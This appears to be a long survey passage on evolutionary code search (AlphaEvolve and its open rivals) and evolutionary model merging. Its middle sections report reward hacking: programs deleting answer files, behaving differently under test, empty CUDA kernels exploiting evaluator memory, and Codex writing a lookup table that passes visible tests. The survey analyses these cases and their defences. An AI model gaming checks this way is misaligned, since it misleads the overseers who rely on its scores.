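In the kernel result, Gemini models proposed edits that made Gemini's training faster, and AlphaEvolve can in turn use later Gemini models. Novikov and colleagues accurately describe this as Gemini optimising its own training process, but the description is easy to overinterpret.

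AlphaEvolve selected kernels by their running time. It did not compare Gemini models or test whether a model trained with the faster kernel wrote better edits. The new rule changes how the chip divides up the multiplication but not the mathematical operation, so there is no reason to expect training to produce a different model. Google gets the same model slightly sooner, or can spend the saved time on more training. The scheduling rule helps even less directly, by freeing machines for any of Google's work.

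AlphaEvolve's selection does not act on the models, because its archive does not hold several models or score them on how well they edit programs. A single 1% saving also does not compound unless each new generation of models finds savings that the previous one missed. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each round of this feedback takes months.

They also propose a more direct connection, which is to train future models on what AlphaEvolve's searches produce. That would change the models' weights and could make them better at proposing edits, but it would be ordinary training and wouldn't involve selecting among competing models. AlphaEvolve still comes closest to evolving its own method of variation when it evolves its prompt instructions, which are stored in a separate database.

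### Later results and deployments

AlphaEvolve has kept producing mathematical records. In March 2026, it raised the lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers by one each, according to the Vietnamese news report *Google gây sốc* (Znews). The old bounds had stood for 6 to 20 years. A Ramsey number *R*(*r*, *s*) is the smallest number of people at a party that guarantees either *r* who all know each other or *s* who are all strangers to each other. The bound for *R*(3, 13) went from 60 to 61, which means that a party of 60 can have no 3 people who all know each other and no 13 who are all strangers.

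Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to find structures that help prove how hard certain computing problems are to solve even approximately. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* stresses that such work needs either an expert to certify the result or a proof that a computer can check.

In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues said that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's chips, and that a circuit it proposed had gone into the next generation. They also credited it with cutting the data that Spanner, Google's large database system, writes for each request by 20%. In a model for managing electricity grids, AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases with a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

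In December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview for customers outside Google. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced general availability on 9 July 2026. Customers run the evaluator on their own computers and send the scores back to Google. The payments company Klarna reported that a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs doubled the speed of one of its training pipelines. The retailer Coolblue reported that 200 iterations cut the error in its demand forecasts by over 5%.

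These figures come from Google and its customers, in announcements that leave out any failed searches. A laboratory at Old Dominion University makes the doubtful claim that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a mortality formula from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The laboratory may not have supplied the literature, but Gemini's training data could easily have included the formula.

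AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but other developers have built similar open systems. Georgiev and colleagues name OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve as examples. OpenEvolve dates from 2025, and *CVEvolve* (2026) credits it to Asankhaya Sharma. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces a system of the same name that combines islands with interchangeable language models, including open-weight ones.

CodeEvolve's developers compared the three open systems on nine problems, with the same settings and budget for each, and CodeEvolve beat both of the others on six. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of the nine, but this comparison is looser because it uses published numbers and doesn't match the budget. The developers were testing their own system on only nine problems, so the results don't settle which system is best. They do suggest that AlphaEvolve's results don't depend entirely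 on Google's private code and models. Open code also lets outsiders record every edit in a run and study how the search reached its score, which they can't do from a list of final results.

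## What program search changes, and when its scores are false

A program search usually ends with a single best score, which can come from a new algorithm, better settings for an old one, or a flaw in the evaluator. To tell these apart, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) records every program, prompt and score in 121 searches.

The searches used four open systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX) and five language models. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square, and ten programming contest problems. Each search ran for 100 iterations, and together they produced the 10,672 programs in the EvoTrace dataset. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can go back to any point in a recorded search and run it again, with or without changes.

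### Which edits raise the score

Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine kinds. The parcel-packing function can illustrate all of them:

| Kind of edit | Example in a parcel-packing program |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Change a threshold from 9 kg to 9.5 kg |
| Local refinement | Add a rule for ties between equally full boxes |
| Architectural change | Replace "first box with room" with a search over whole arrangements |
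| Composition | Add a second pass that swaps parcels between boxes |
| Efficiency | Find the fullest box with a faster lookup |
| Bug fix | Handle an empty shipment |
| Pruning | Delete the second pass |
| Refactor | Rename variables and reorder functions |
| External dependency | Import an optimisation library |

A language model labelled the edits. To check its labels, the first author labelled 200 of the edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two gave exactly the same set of labels in 74.5% of cases.

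Hyperparameter tuning, which changes only the constants in a program, was the most common kind of edit, but the kinds most likely to raise the score were rarer. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside library as for other edits, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits, and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes.

The first of those figures is the least reliable, because it rests on only 104 edits and this was the one category where the model and the human labeller did not agree. About two-thirds of all edits also have more than one label. In the study's example of an external dependency, the edit imported two numerical libraries but also replaced the whole algorithm, so the import may not have caused the improvement.

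Tuning edits account for a good part of the progress because there are so many of them, though a typical one achieves little. They were 1.32 times as common among the edits that set a new best score as among edits in general.

### Recycled lines and short lineages

In the median search, about 30% of the lines the model added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. In one search, an edit changed a constant from 0.99992 to 0.99988. A few iterations later the old value came back, then disappeared, then came back again. The usual interval between deletion and return was five iterations.

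The abstract calls the returning lines byte-identical, but according to an appendix, the 30% also includes lines that came back with different numbers and changes that affected only comments or spacing. The share rose during the search in 118 of the 121 runs, which is partly expected because the number of deleted lines grows with every edit. Restoring an old line is also sometimes the right way to undo a bad change. Still, the model often proposes things the search has already tried, and Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing it what earlier edits deleted.

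Edit format may matter more than the choice of model. On one contest problem, when a model wrote its edits as diffs, the format AlphaEvolve normally uses, 20% of the changed lines were old lines with new numbers. That share fell to 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program each time.

Lineages were short. The median winning program was four edits away from the starting program on the contest problems and six on the mathematical ones. In a search that tried about 100 programs, more than nine-tenths of them were therefore not ancestors of the winner. Some may have helped anyway, by appearing in a prompt as inspiration, which a lineage doesn't record. But four to six edits leave little room for a long series of stepping stones. (AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program took 15, so longer searches may look different.)

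### How much is tuning

Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether a model finds a new best program by luck or would do so again. They took 36 such breakthroughs and gave a model the original prompt for each one ten more times. Nearly all the new programs ran, but their text almost never matched the original. The median replay reached 76% of the original program's score.

The researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the particular program is not. This doesn't quite follow, because the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the improvement. If the parent already had 80% of the new score, a replay that reached 76% would have scored below the parent. One of their illustrative cases, which they label "parent-revert", recovered 96% of the score.

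Their tuning experiment is more informative. They write a program as *p* = *s*(*θ*), where *s* is its structure and *θ* is the list of constants in it (not a model's weights, as in the earlier notation for agents). They then take a program *s*₀ from the middle of a search, keep its structure fixed, and look for the best constants. The tuning gap is

*Δ*(*s*₀) = (best score of the whole search) − (best score of *s*₀ after tuning).

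A large gap would mean that the later iterations found something that tuning the constants alone could not. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning would have done at least as well.

To find the constants, a language model picked out up to eight numbers worth changing. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next values to test, then tried 24 combinations. Tuning improved 22 of 36 mid-search programs. For 15 of them, the researchers also compared the tuned score with the search's final best score, and tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. The most extreme case was a problem about spreading points so that no three form a very small triangle. Evolution had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program from the same search reached 0.886.

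So on mathematical problems, a conventional method that takes little compute could often have replaced the later part of the search. The earlier part was still needed to make the structural changes in the programs that this method tuned. The result also makes it harder to compare systems by their best scores, since one system may score higher only because its program happens to have more useful constants to adjust.

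### Simple baselines

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both did better than versions of themselves without evolution, but the prompts in those versions never included a good program. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares code evolution with two more demanding baselines. The first samples many programs independently from a language model and keeps the best. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generates a batch of programs, randomly selects some that ran successfully to include in the next prompt, and repeats this for a few rounds. Neither baseline uses scores to choose parents.

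They compared the baselines with Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve and with AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions. Each comparison held the main resource equal, whether that was money, time or the number of programs.

| Tasks | Compared with | Independent sampling did as well or better | Sequential sampling did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
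| 10 programming-contest problems | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

On the machine-learning competitions, showing the model earlier programs clearly helped, but choosing those programs by score brought no visible advantage at this scale. Risi works at Sakana AI, and the lead developer of ShinkaEvolve helped with the runs, so the test was unlikely to be biased against evolutionary search.

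The comparison was small, though. The mathematical searches cost $20 each, and ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. The baselines also used the strongest Gemini 2.5 model throughout, while ShinkaEvolve mixed in cheaper ones. On the 11-dimensional kissing problem, all three methods reached between 402 and 438 spheres, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. FunSearch needed about a million attempts for its cap set results, and these experiments did not test whether sampling without selection would keep up over a search of that length.

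Gideoni and colleagues expect their result to hold at larger budgets. They cite a later paper by George Tsoukalas and others, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and reported that a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs. Some of them had also worked on AlphaEvolve and had no obvious reason to play it down. Their result supports the expectation, although proof search is a different kind of task.

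The user's problem formulation and prompt affected the results more than the choice of search method did. On the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions, and the three methods they ran all reached 0.3482, an improvement almost twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, and in one of three runs without the hints.

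Another of their experiments shows that noise in the evaluator alone can make a search report a false score. The task was to design a scaffold that helps a small language model answer questions from a mathematics competition. Each method picked the scaffold with the best accuracy on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for every automated method, but by only about 5 for a plain majority vote, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is used. The majority vote was also more accurate than all the evolved scaffolds.

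The main problem was that each scaffold had only three attempts at each question, which made its score noisy, though the 2025 questions were probably harder too. A search that tries about 50 scaffolds and keeps the one with the highest score tends to keep a lucky one. The chosen scaffolds' accuracy on the 2024 questions also fell when the researchers gave them ten attempts per question. Retesting the best fifth of the candidates before choosing among them helped find a scaffold whose accuracy did not drop.

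### How selection finds gaps in an evaluator

Luck disappears on a second test, but a gap in the evaluator doesn't. Suppose again that the parcel evaluator forgets to check whether every parcel ended up in a box. The honest function A packs all 40 kg into five boxes and scores 80. Three edits could then follow:

1. The first limits the number of boxes to four, perhaps by mistake. The last 6 kg parcel stays on the floor, 34 kg fill 40 kg of capacity, and the score rises to 85.
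2. Another lowers the limit to three. The boxes now hold 28 kg out of 30, which scores 93.
3. A third empties any box that isn't full. Two full boxes remain, half the shipment is on the floor, and the score is 100.

Each edit to these functions raised the score that determines which functions have offspring, so the next edit started from a function that packed worse but scored higher. No intent is needed for this to happen. It is enough that edits can reach programs with false scores, and that those scores are higher than the accurate scores of other programs. The danger grows as accurately scored programs approach the best possible score, because once they reach it, only a false score can be higher.

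A language model that writes the edits may find such gaps more easily, because it can read the evaluation rules and has seen many shortcuts in its training data. But evolutionary search found such gaps long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) collects first-hand accounts. In one experiment, candidates had to produce output that matched files of correct answers. One program deleted the files when it ran, and the evaluator then gave every program full marks because it had no answers left to compare against.

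In another case, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Copying speeds in the main population still rose. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

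AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches had the same problem, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon" and attribute to two causes. The first is that the evaluator checks only certain points when a condition has to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative and the evaluator tests it at a thousand points, a candidate can raise its score by dipping below zero between them. The second is relying on answers from a cheap, unreliable language model. Georgiev and colleagues don't report how often either happened. Anyone with the finished object can usually recheck a mathematical claim more strictly, so this kind of false score is less likely than most to survive publication.

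### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI published a false result of this kind. Its AI CUDA Engineer combined language models with evolution to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

Outsiders tested the kernels and could not confirm the speed-ups. In a statement reported on 24 February in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

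The statement is brief, but it fits a flaw described in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a standard set of kernel-writing tasks. The flaw can work like this:

1. The evaluator runs a trusted version of the calculation, which leaves the right answer in the chip's memory.
2. The evaluator runs the candidate kernel, which gets the same region of memory for its own output.
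3. The kernel does nothing.
4. The evaluator reads that region, finds the right answer still there, and records a correct result in almost no time.

A kernel that skips the calculation is faster than any kernel that does it, so once an empty kernel passes the correctness check, selection for speed will favor it over every kernel that does the work. A 100-fold speed-up over well-tuned code should itself have been a warning, since AlphaEvolve's kernel improvements were 23% and 32%.

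Sakana AI later revised the work. The new paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, says that existing benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and introduces a replacement, robust-kbench, which tests kernels in more varied conditions. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also lists kernels that contain real CUDA code but never call it, and kernels that do their work where the timer doesn't measure it. Fixing one loophole may not be enough. The lab reports that new exploits appear after the known ones are patched and are often harder to detect.

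### Visible tests and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) built *SpecBench* to measure how far a score can differ from the quality it is meant to represent. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to the core of an operating system. For each task, a coding agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. A second set, hidden from the agent, checks those features in combination. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test may require both in one query. The reward hacking gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

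An outer search decides which version of the code the agent should work on next. AIDE keeps a tree of versions and extends the most promising one. Autoresearch works along a single line but keeps the best version so far, and Linear continues from the latest version. The agents don't change, so the searches store only artifacts.

Almost every combination of agent and search passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden test scores under all three searches. Large gaps were more common on large tasks. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

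The worst case came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. During an AIDE search, OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. AIDE chose the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

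In this case the agent wrote the exploit, and selection then favored it over legitimate solutions. But selection can't be the main cause of the gaps overall, because Claude Code's gap was just as large under Linear, which doesn't select by score. An agent that can run the visible tests will adjust its code until they pass, whether or not there is an archive.

Much of the gap may also reflect limited ability more than any shortcut. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It still fits the definition of reward hacking used here, since its score was high and it didn't work. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also suggests that limited ability is a cause.

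A compiler that Claude wrote under continuous human supervision showed the same gap, passing 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In most of the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program. Its developers had worked from a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs, all of them valid, so they had not tested whether it rejected invalid ones.

The gap stayed above zero however long the search ran, and the worst cases often became worse. Zhao and colleagues had found a stronger trend in an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, where the agents improved kernels and contest programs rather than themselves. The visible score improved without the hidden one in 73.8% of the kernel searches and 46.8% of the contest searches. On the kernels, the difference between the visible and hidden success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after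 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The kernel figure probably overstates the problem. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden one was the speed of training a whole model with it. A real twofold speedup in a kernel can make no measurable difference to training if the kernel accounts for little of the total time, and the study would count that as reward hacking. The contest figure is closer to ordinary overfitting. It broadly matches the results of Pelleriti and colleagues, who rescored 30 contest results on the organisers' private tests. By their count, the private score rose along with the public one in nine cases, fell in nine, and stayed the same in the rest. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

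### Defences and their limits

The best protection against false scores is an evaluator that checks the whole requirement exactly. A computer can use algebra to check whether AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication methods give the right product for all matrices, and it can check a cap set or a formal proof just as exactly. Few practical tasks allow such a check. Nobody can write down everything a database should do in a form that a machine can check completely, and running time depends on the hardware and on how the evaluator measures it.

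Held-out tests are the usual substitute, and opinions differ on how well they work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, found that held-out tests added very little to detection, whereas a language model that read the code was highly effective in clear-cut cases. This conflicts with SpecBench less than it seems to, because SpecBench's hidden tests cover combinations that the visible ones leave out, so they catch incomplete code as well as cheating. A person or model reading the code is better placed to recognise that a lookup table is a cheat.

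Both defences weaken if the search uses them for selection. If hidden tests decide which candidates survive, the archive fills with programs that happen to pass them, and the tests are no longer effectively hidden. A language model that judges each candidate becomes part of the evaluator and has its own gaps, as happened in the AlphaEvolve searches that relied on cheap models. Asking the agent to check itself is no more dependable. In their earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had the model review its own search for signs of reward hacking whenever the score improved. The rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on contest problems.

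Adding visible tests also has mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues let the agent see tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, it grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent could not meet so many requirements at once.

The remaining defence is to isolate the evaluator from the candidates. FunSearch runs each program in a sandbox, and AlphaEvolve edits only the blocks that the user has marked. Isolation prevents tampering, which means changing the code that runs, scores, records or selects candidates in a way that makes the result misleading. Making the answer files read-only would have stopped the program that deleted them. But the empty kernels and the lookup-table compiler did well under the rules as written, without needing to change the evaluator. Isolation is also harder when the candidates are agents that rewrite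 their own scaffolds, because some of the code that reports on an agent's work may be part of the agent.

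## Model merging by evolutionary search

Evolutionary model merging produces new models, whereas FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve programs and leave the language model unchanged. Merging combines the weights or layers of existing models into a single model without further gradient training.

Akiba and colleagues released their method in March 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published it. At the time, people who merged models mostly chose the proportions by intuition and trial and error. Akiba and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to choose them instead. In their main test, they combined a Japanese language model with two English maths models, hoping to get one that could solve maths problems in Japanese.

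### Mixing two models at one layer

The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models' weights. More refined methods use task vectors. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus its base model's weights, so it records what the fine-tuning changed.

Suppose a layer has only four weights, and a Japanese model and a maths model both started from the same base:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
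|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Change in the Japanese model | +0.40 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the maths model | 0 | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Plain average of the two models | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| TIES merge | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The plain average halves every change that only one model made, and at weight 3 the two changes partly cancel. TIES-Merging is designed to avoid both problems. It first sets the smallest changes to zero, which in this example are those at weight 4. For each remaining weight, it picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. At weight 3, this keeps the maths model's +0.20 and drops the Japanese model's −0.10.

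Akiba and colleagues combined TIES with DARE, which deletes a random share of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. This leaves two numbers to choose for each source model, the share of its changes to keep and the weight to give them.

This arithmetic works only if the same position means roughly the same thing in every model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that a network's internal units can change places without affecting its output, so two networks trained separately may have the same features in different positions. Averaging them would mix unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from a shared base usually stay close to that base and keep its ordering of units. The three source models that Akiba and colleagues used all came from Mistral-7B-v0.1.

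### How CMA-ES proposes a recipe

Each candidate in the weight search is a recipe, which is a list of numbers. The method allows separate numbers for each layer, but the researchers saw no notable benefit from this with their limited data. The recipe for the model they reported has six numbers, two for each of the three source models.

CMA-ES, short for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy, does not edit a parent recipe. It maintains a bell-shaped probability distribution over all possible recipes and repeats four steps:

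1. It draws a batch of recipes from the distribution. With six numbers, the settings used here give a batch of nine.
2. The system builds a merged model from each recipe and scores it.
3. CMA-ES moves the centre of the distribution towards the recipes that scored best.
4. It stretches the distribution along the directions in which good recipes lay, and adjusts its overall width.

For example, if the best recipes all give heavy weight to both the Japanese model and one of the maths models, more recipes in the next batch will do the same. The search started with every number centred on 0.5 and ran for 1,000 trials, or about 111 batches.

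The search scored each merged model by its accuracy on 1,069 maths word problems that the researchers had translated into Japanese from GSM8K, a standard English set. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. Scoring the models this way took more than a million answers in total.

After CMA-ES uses a batch's scores to update the distribution, it doesn't use those recipes again, though the best one found so far may become the final result. No recipe has an identifiable parent, so there are no lineages. The search also can't return to an old, mediocre recipe and develop it further, so it has no archive in the sense used for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

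### Searching for a path through the layers

The second search changes the route that data takes through the layers, without changing the weights inside them. For example, data might go from the tenth layer of one model to the twelfth layer of another.

Two models with 32 layers each allow about 6 × 10¹⁰⁸ paths of up to 60 steps through their layers. To shrink the search, Akiba and colleagues placed three copies of all 64 layers in a row, which gives 192 slots. A candidate has one number per slot, and the merged model includes the layer in that slot if the number is positive. This still leaves 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, combinations.

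A candidate also contains scaling factors, which strengthen or weaken the signal between layers that were not neighbours in their original model. Without them, a layer may receive inputs unlike any it received during training. CMA-ES evolved the slots and factors together for 100 generations of 128 candidates, each scored by its accuracy on batches of the same translated problems.

The two searches can also run one after the other. The researchers first merged the weights, then added the merged model to the pool and searched for a path through its layers and those of a source model. Pairing it with the original Japanese model worked best. The resulting paths had more layers than a single source model, so the final models had about 10 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

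### The Japanese maths and vision models

MGSM-JA has 250 maths problems in Japanese, none of which the search had used. JP-LMEH averages nine tests of general Japanese ability.

| Model | MGSM-JA | JP-LMEH |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma 7B (Japanese) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath 7B (English maths) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel 7B (English maths) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Evolved weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved layer path | 36.4 | 53.2 |
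| Both | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 | – |

These models are long out of date, but comparing the merges with their sources still shows what the method did. Much of the gain came from making existing skill usable in Japanese. WizardMath could already do the mathematics, since it solved 83.2% of the GSM8K problems in English. Akiba and colleagues examined a larger merge closely and found that the evolved layer path helped mainly by getting the model to answer in Japanese and to understand the Japanese question.

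The search made a substantial difference. Merging the same three models with TIES and DARE at standard settings gave 35.2 on MGSM-JA, compared with 52.0 for the evolved recipe. Fine-tuning a source model on the same 1,069 problems reached 43.2 at best, and that model scored only 55.9 on the general Japanese tests. The benefit of combining the two searches is less certain, since the combination scored 55.2, which is only eight more correct answers than 52.0 (138 compared with 130).

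Akiba and colleagues also emphasise that their 7-billion-parameter model surpassed a 70-billion-parameter Japanese model on JP-LMEH. The larger model was Japanese StableLM 70B, which scored 68.3. Swallow 70B, another model of that size in their table, outscored their model with 71.5.

For the vision-language test, they merged Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and gave zero to any answer in a different language from the reference.

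| Model | JA-VG-VQA-500 | JA-VLM-Bench-In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 14.3 | 41.1 |
| TIES merge without a search | 16.0 | 46.5 |
| Evolved weights | 19.7 | 51.2 |
| Evolved layer path | 16.8 | 46.5 |
| Both | 20.4 | 47.6 |

Ordinary merging produced about half of the largest improvement on the second benchmark, which has 50 questions about images with Japanese content. Adding the layer search to the weight search lowered the score on this benchmark.

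### Where the method stands in 2026

Song and Zheng list evolutionary optimisation as one family of merging methods, alongside weight averaging, task vector arithmetic, methods such as TIES and DARE that discard some of the fine-tuning changes, and mixture-of-experts designs. MergeKit, the most widely used merging toolkit, includes it.

The main drawback of evolutionary merging is the computation needed for scoring. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, calls this the method's bottleneck and presents MERGE³, which reduces the computation by a factor of up to 50. MERGE³ borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate a student's ability from a limited set of questions.

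### CycleQD: a grid of models for each skill

In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) added a lasting archive to evolutionary merging. They fine-tuned three experts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one each for coding, database queries and operating-system commands. CycleQD, also from Sakana AI, keeps a separate 15 × 15 MAP-Elites grid for each skill. In the coding grid, a model's database and operating-system scores determine its cell, and its coding score determines whether it replaces the model already there.

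The search cycles through three grids. At each step, it draws two parents from the current grid, merges their task vectors in random proportions, mutates the result, and considers the offspring for inclusion in all three grids. A model can therefore be kept for one skill and pass on its weights when the search turns to another.

Merging alone can only produce mixtures of the three experts, so the mutation step splits each layer's changes into their main components and randomly rescales them. After 1,200 generations, CycleQD combines the best model from each grid into a final model.

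| Model | Coding | Databases | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database expert | 65.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
| Plain average of the three experts | 72.9 | 24.7 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| CMA-ES merge | 69.3 | 41.2 | 30.2 | 46.9 |
| NSGA-II merge | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.0 | 41.6 | 38.5 | 53.7 |

CycleQD has the best average of the merged models, but it leads NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for balancing several goals, by only 0.8 points, and Kuroki and colleagues give no margin of error. The archive alone also contributed little. Ordinary MAP-Elites, without mutation or the rotation between skills, averaged 47.6. Adding rotation raised this to 49.4, adding mutation raised it to 51.7, and adding a preference for strong all-round parents raised it to 52.4. Replacing the component-based mutation with random noise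 did worse than using no mutation.

### M2N2: competition for credit

MAP-Elites needs a person to decide which differences between models are worth preserving. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, argue that this becomes harder as models and tasks grow more complex. Their system, Model Merging of Natural Niches (M2N2), instead makes the models in its archive compete for credit on each test question. A model *θᵢ* has the fitness

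*f*(*θᵢ*) = Σⱼ *cⱼ* · *s*(*xⱼ* | *θᵢ*) / (*zⱼ*^α + *ε*), where *zⱼ* = Σₖ *s*(*xⱼ* | *θₖ*).

Here *s*(*xⱼ* | *θᵢ*) is the model's score on question *xⱼ*, and *zⱼ* is the archive's total score on that question. The capacity *cⱼ* is the credit available, which is 1 when answers are either right or wrong, and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. The exponent α sets the strength of competition. M2N2 normally uses α = 1, so the models that solve a question share one unit of credit.

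Suppose the archive holds three near-copies that solve questions 1, 2 and 3, and a specialist that solves only question 4:

| Model | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each near-copy | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Specialist | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without competition, the specialist scores a third as much as each copy. At α = 1 their scores are equal, and a fourth copy would put the specialist ahead, because each copy's score would fall to 0.75. The reward for a skill falls as more models acquire it, so the archive stays varied without anyone having to define variety.

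M2N2 chooses the first parent by this fitness and the second by an attraction score:

*g*(*θ_A*, *θ_B*) = Σⱼ *cⱼ* / (*zⱼ* + *ε*) · max(*s*(*xⱼ* | *θ_B*) − *s*(*xⱼ* | *θ_A*), 0).

Model B's attraction score counts only where B does better than A, and counts more where few other models succeed. If A is one of the near-copies, another copy has a score of 0 and the specialist has a score of 1. M2N2 then picks a random mixing ratio and a random split point in the list of weights. The offspring might take 80% from A and 20% from B before the split, and the reverse after it. The offspring enters the archive if it outperforms the worst model there.

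Abrantes and colleagues varied α in an experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Weaker competition gave faster progress at first, but the search then settled on worse networks. The result is direct evidence that competition helps, though only for networks with 19,210 weights.

Their language-model experiment merged WizardMath with AgentEvol, a model trained to act in simulated environments such as an online shop. M2N2 averaged 63.5 across the math benchmark GSM8K and the shopping benchmark WebShop, against 60.1 for both MAP-Elites and a plain genetic algorithm and 49.1 for CMA-ES. Removing attraction lowered the average to 63.0, which is within the variation between the three runs, and removing the split point lowered it to 61.2. The experiment did not test removing competition alone. The merged model kept nearly all of AgentEvol's shopping ability but lost much of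 WizardMath's math ability, scoring 40.2 on GSM8K, down from 74.2.

### What merged models inherit

A merged model's weights come directly from its source models, and they contain both skills and dispositions, such as how readily the model refuses a harmful request. Selection could in principle favour a disposition because it raised the score or because it accompanied a useful skill. But merged models are still artifacts, because fixed formulas choose the parents and build the offspring, so a disposition cannot spread by influencing how the next model is made.

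Abrantes and colleagues suggest that selection might favour compatibility between models as well as task performance. A model that drifted too far from the rest of the archive could no longer merge successfully with other models and would leave no viable offspring. They therefore expect models that evolve together to remain compatible, but they have not tested this.

There is better evidence that merging passes on traits nobody selected for. When Abrantes and colleagues evolved an image generator using only Japanese captions, the generator still understood English prompts, an ability inherited from its source models. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) also tested several popular merging methods in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* and found that they spread misalignment along with expertise.

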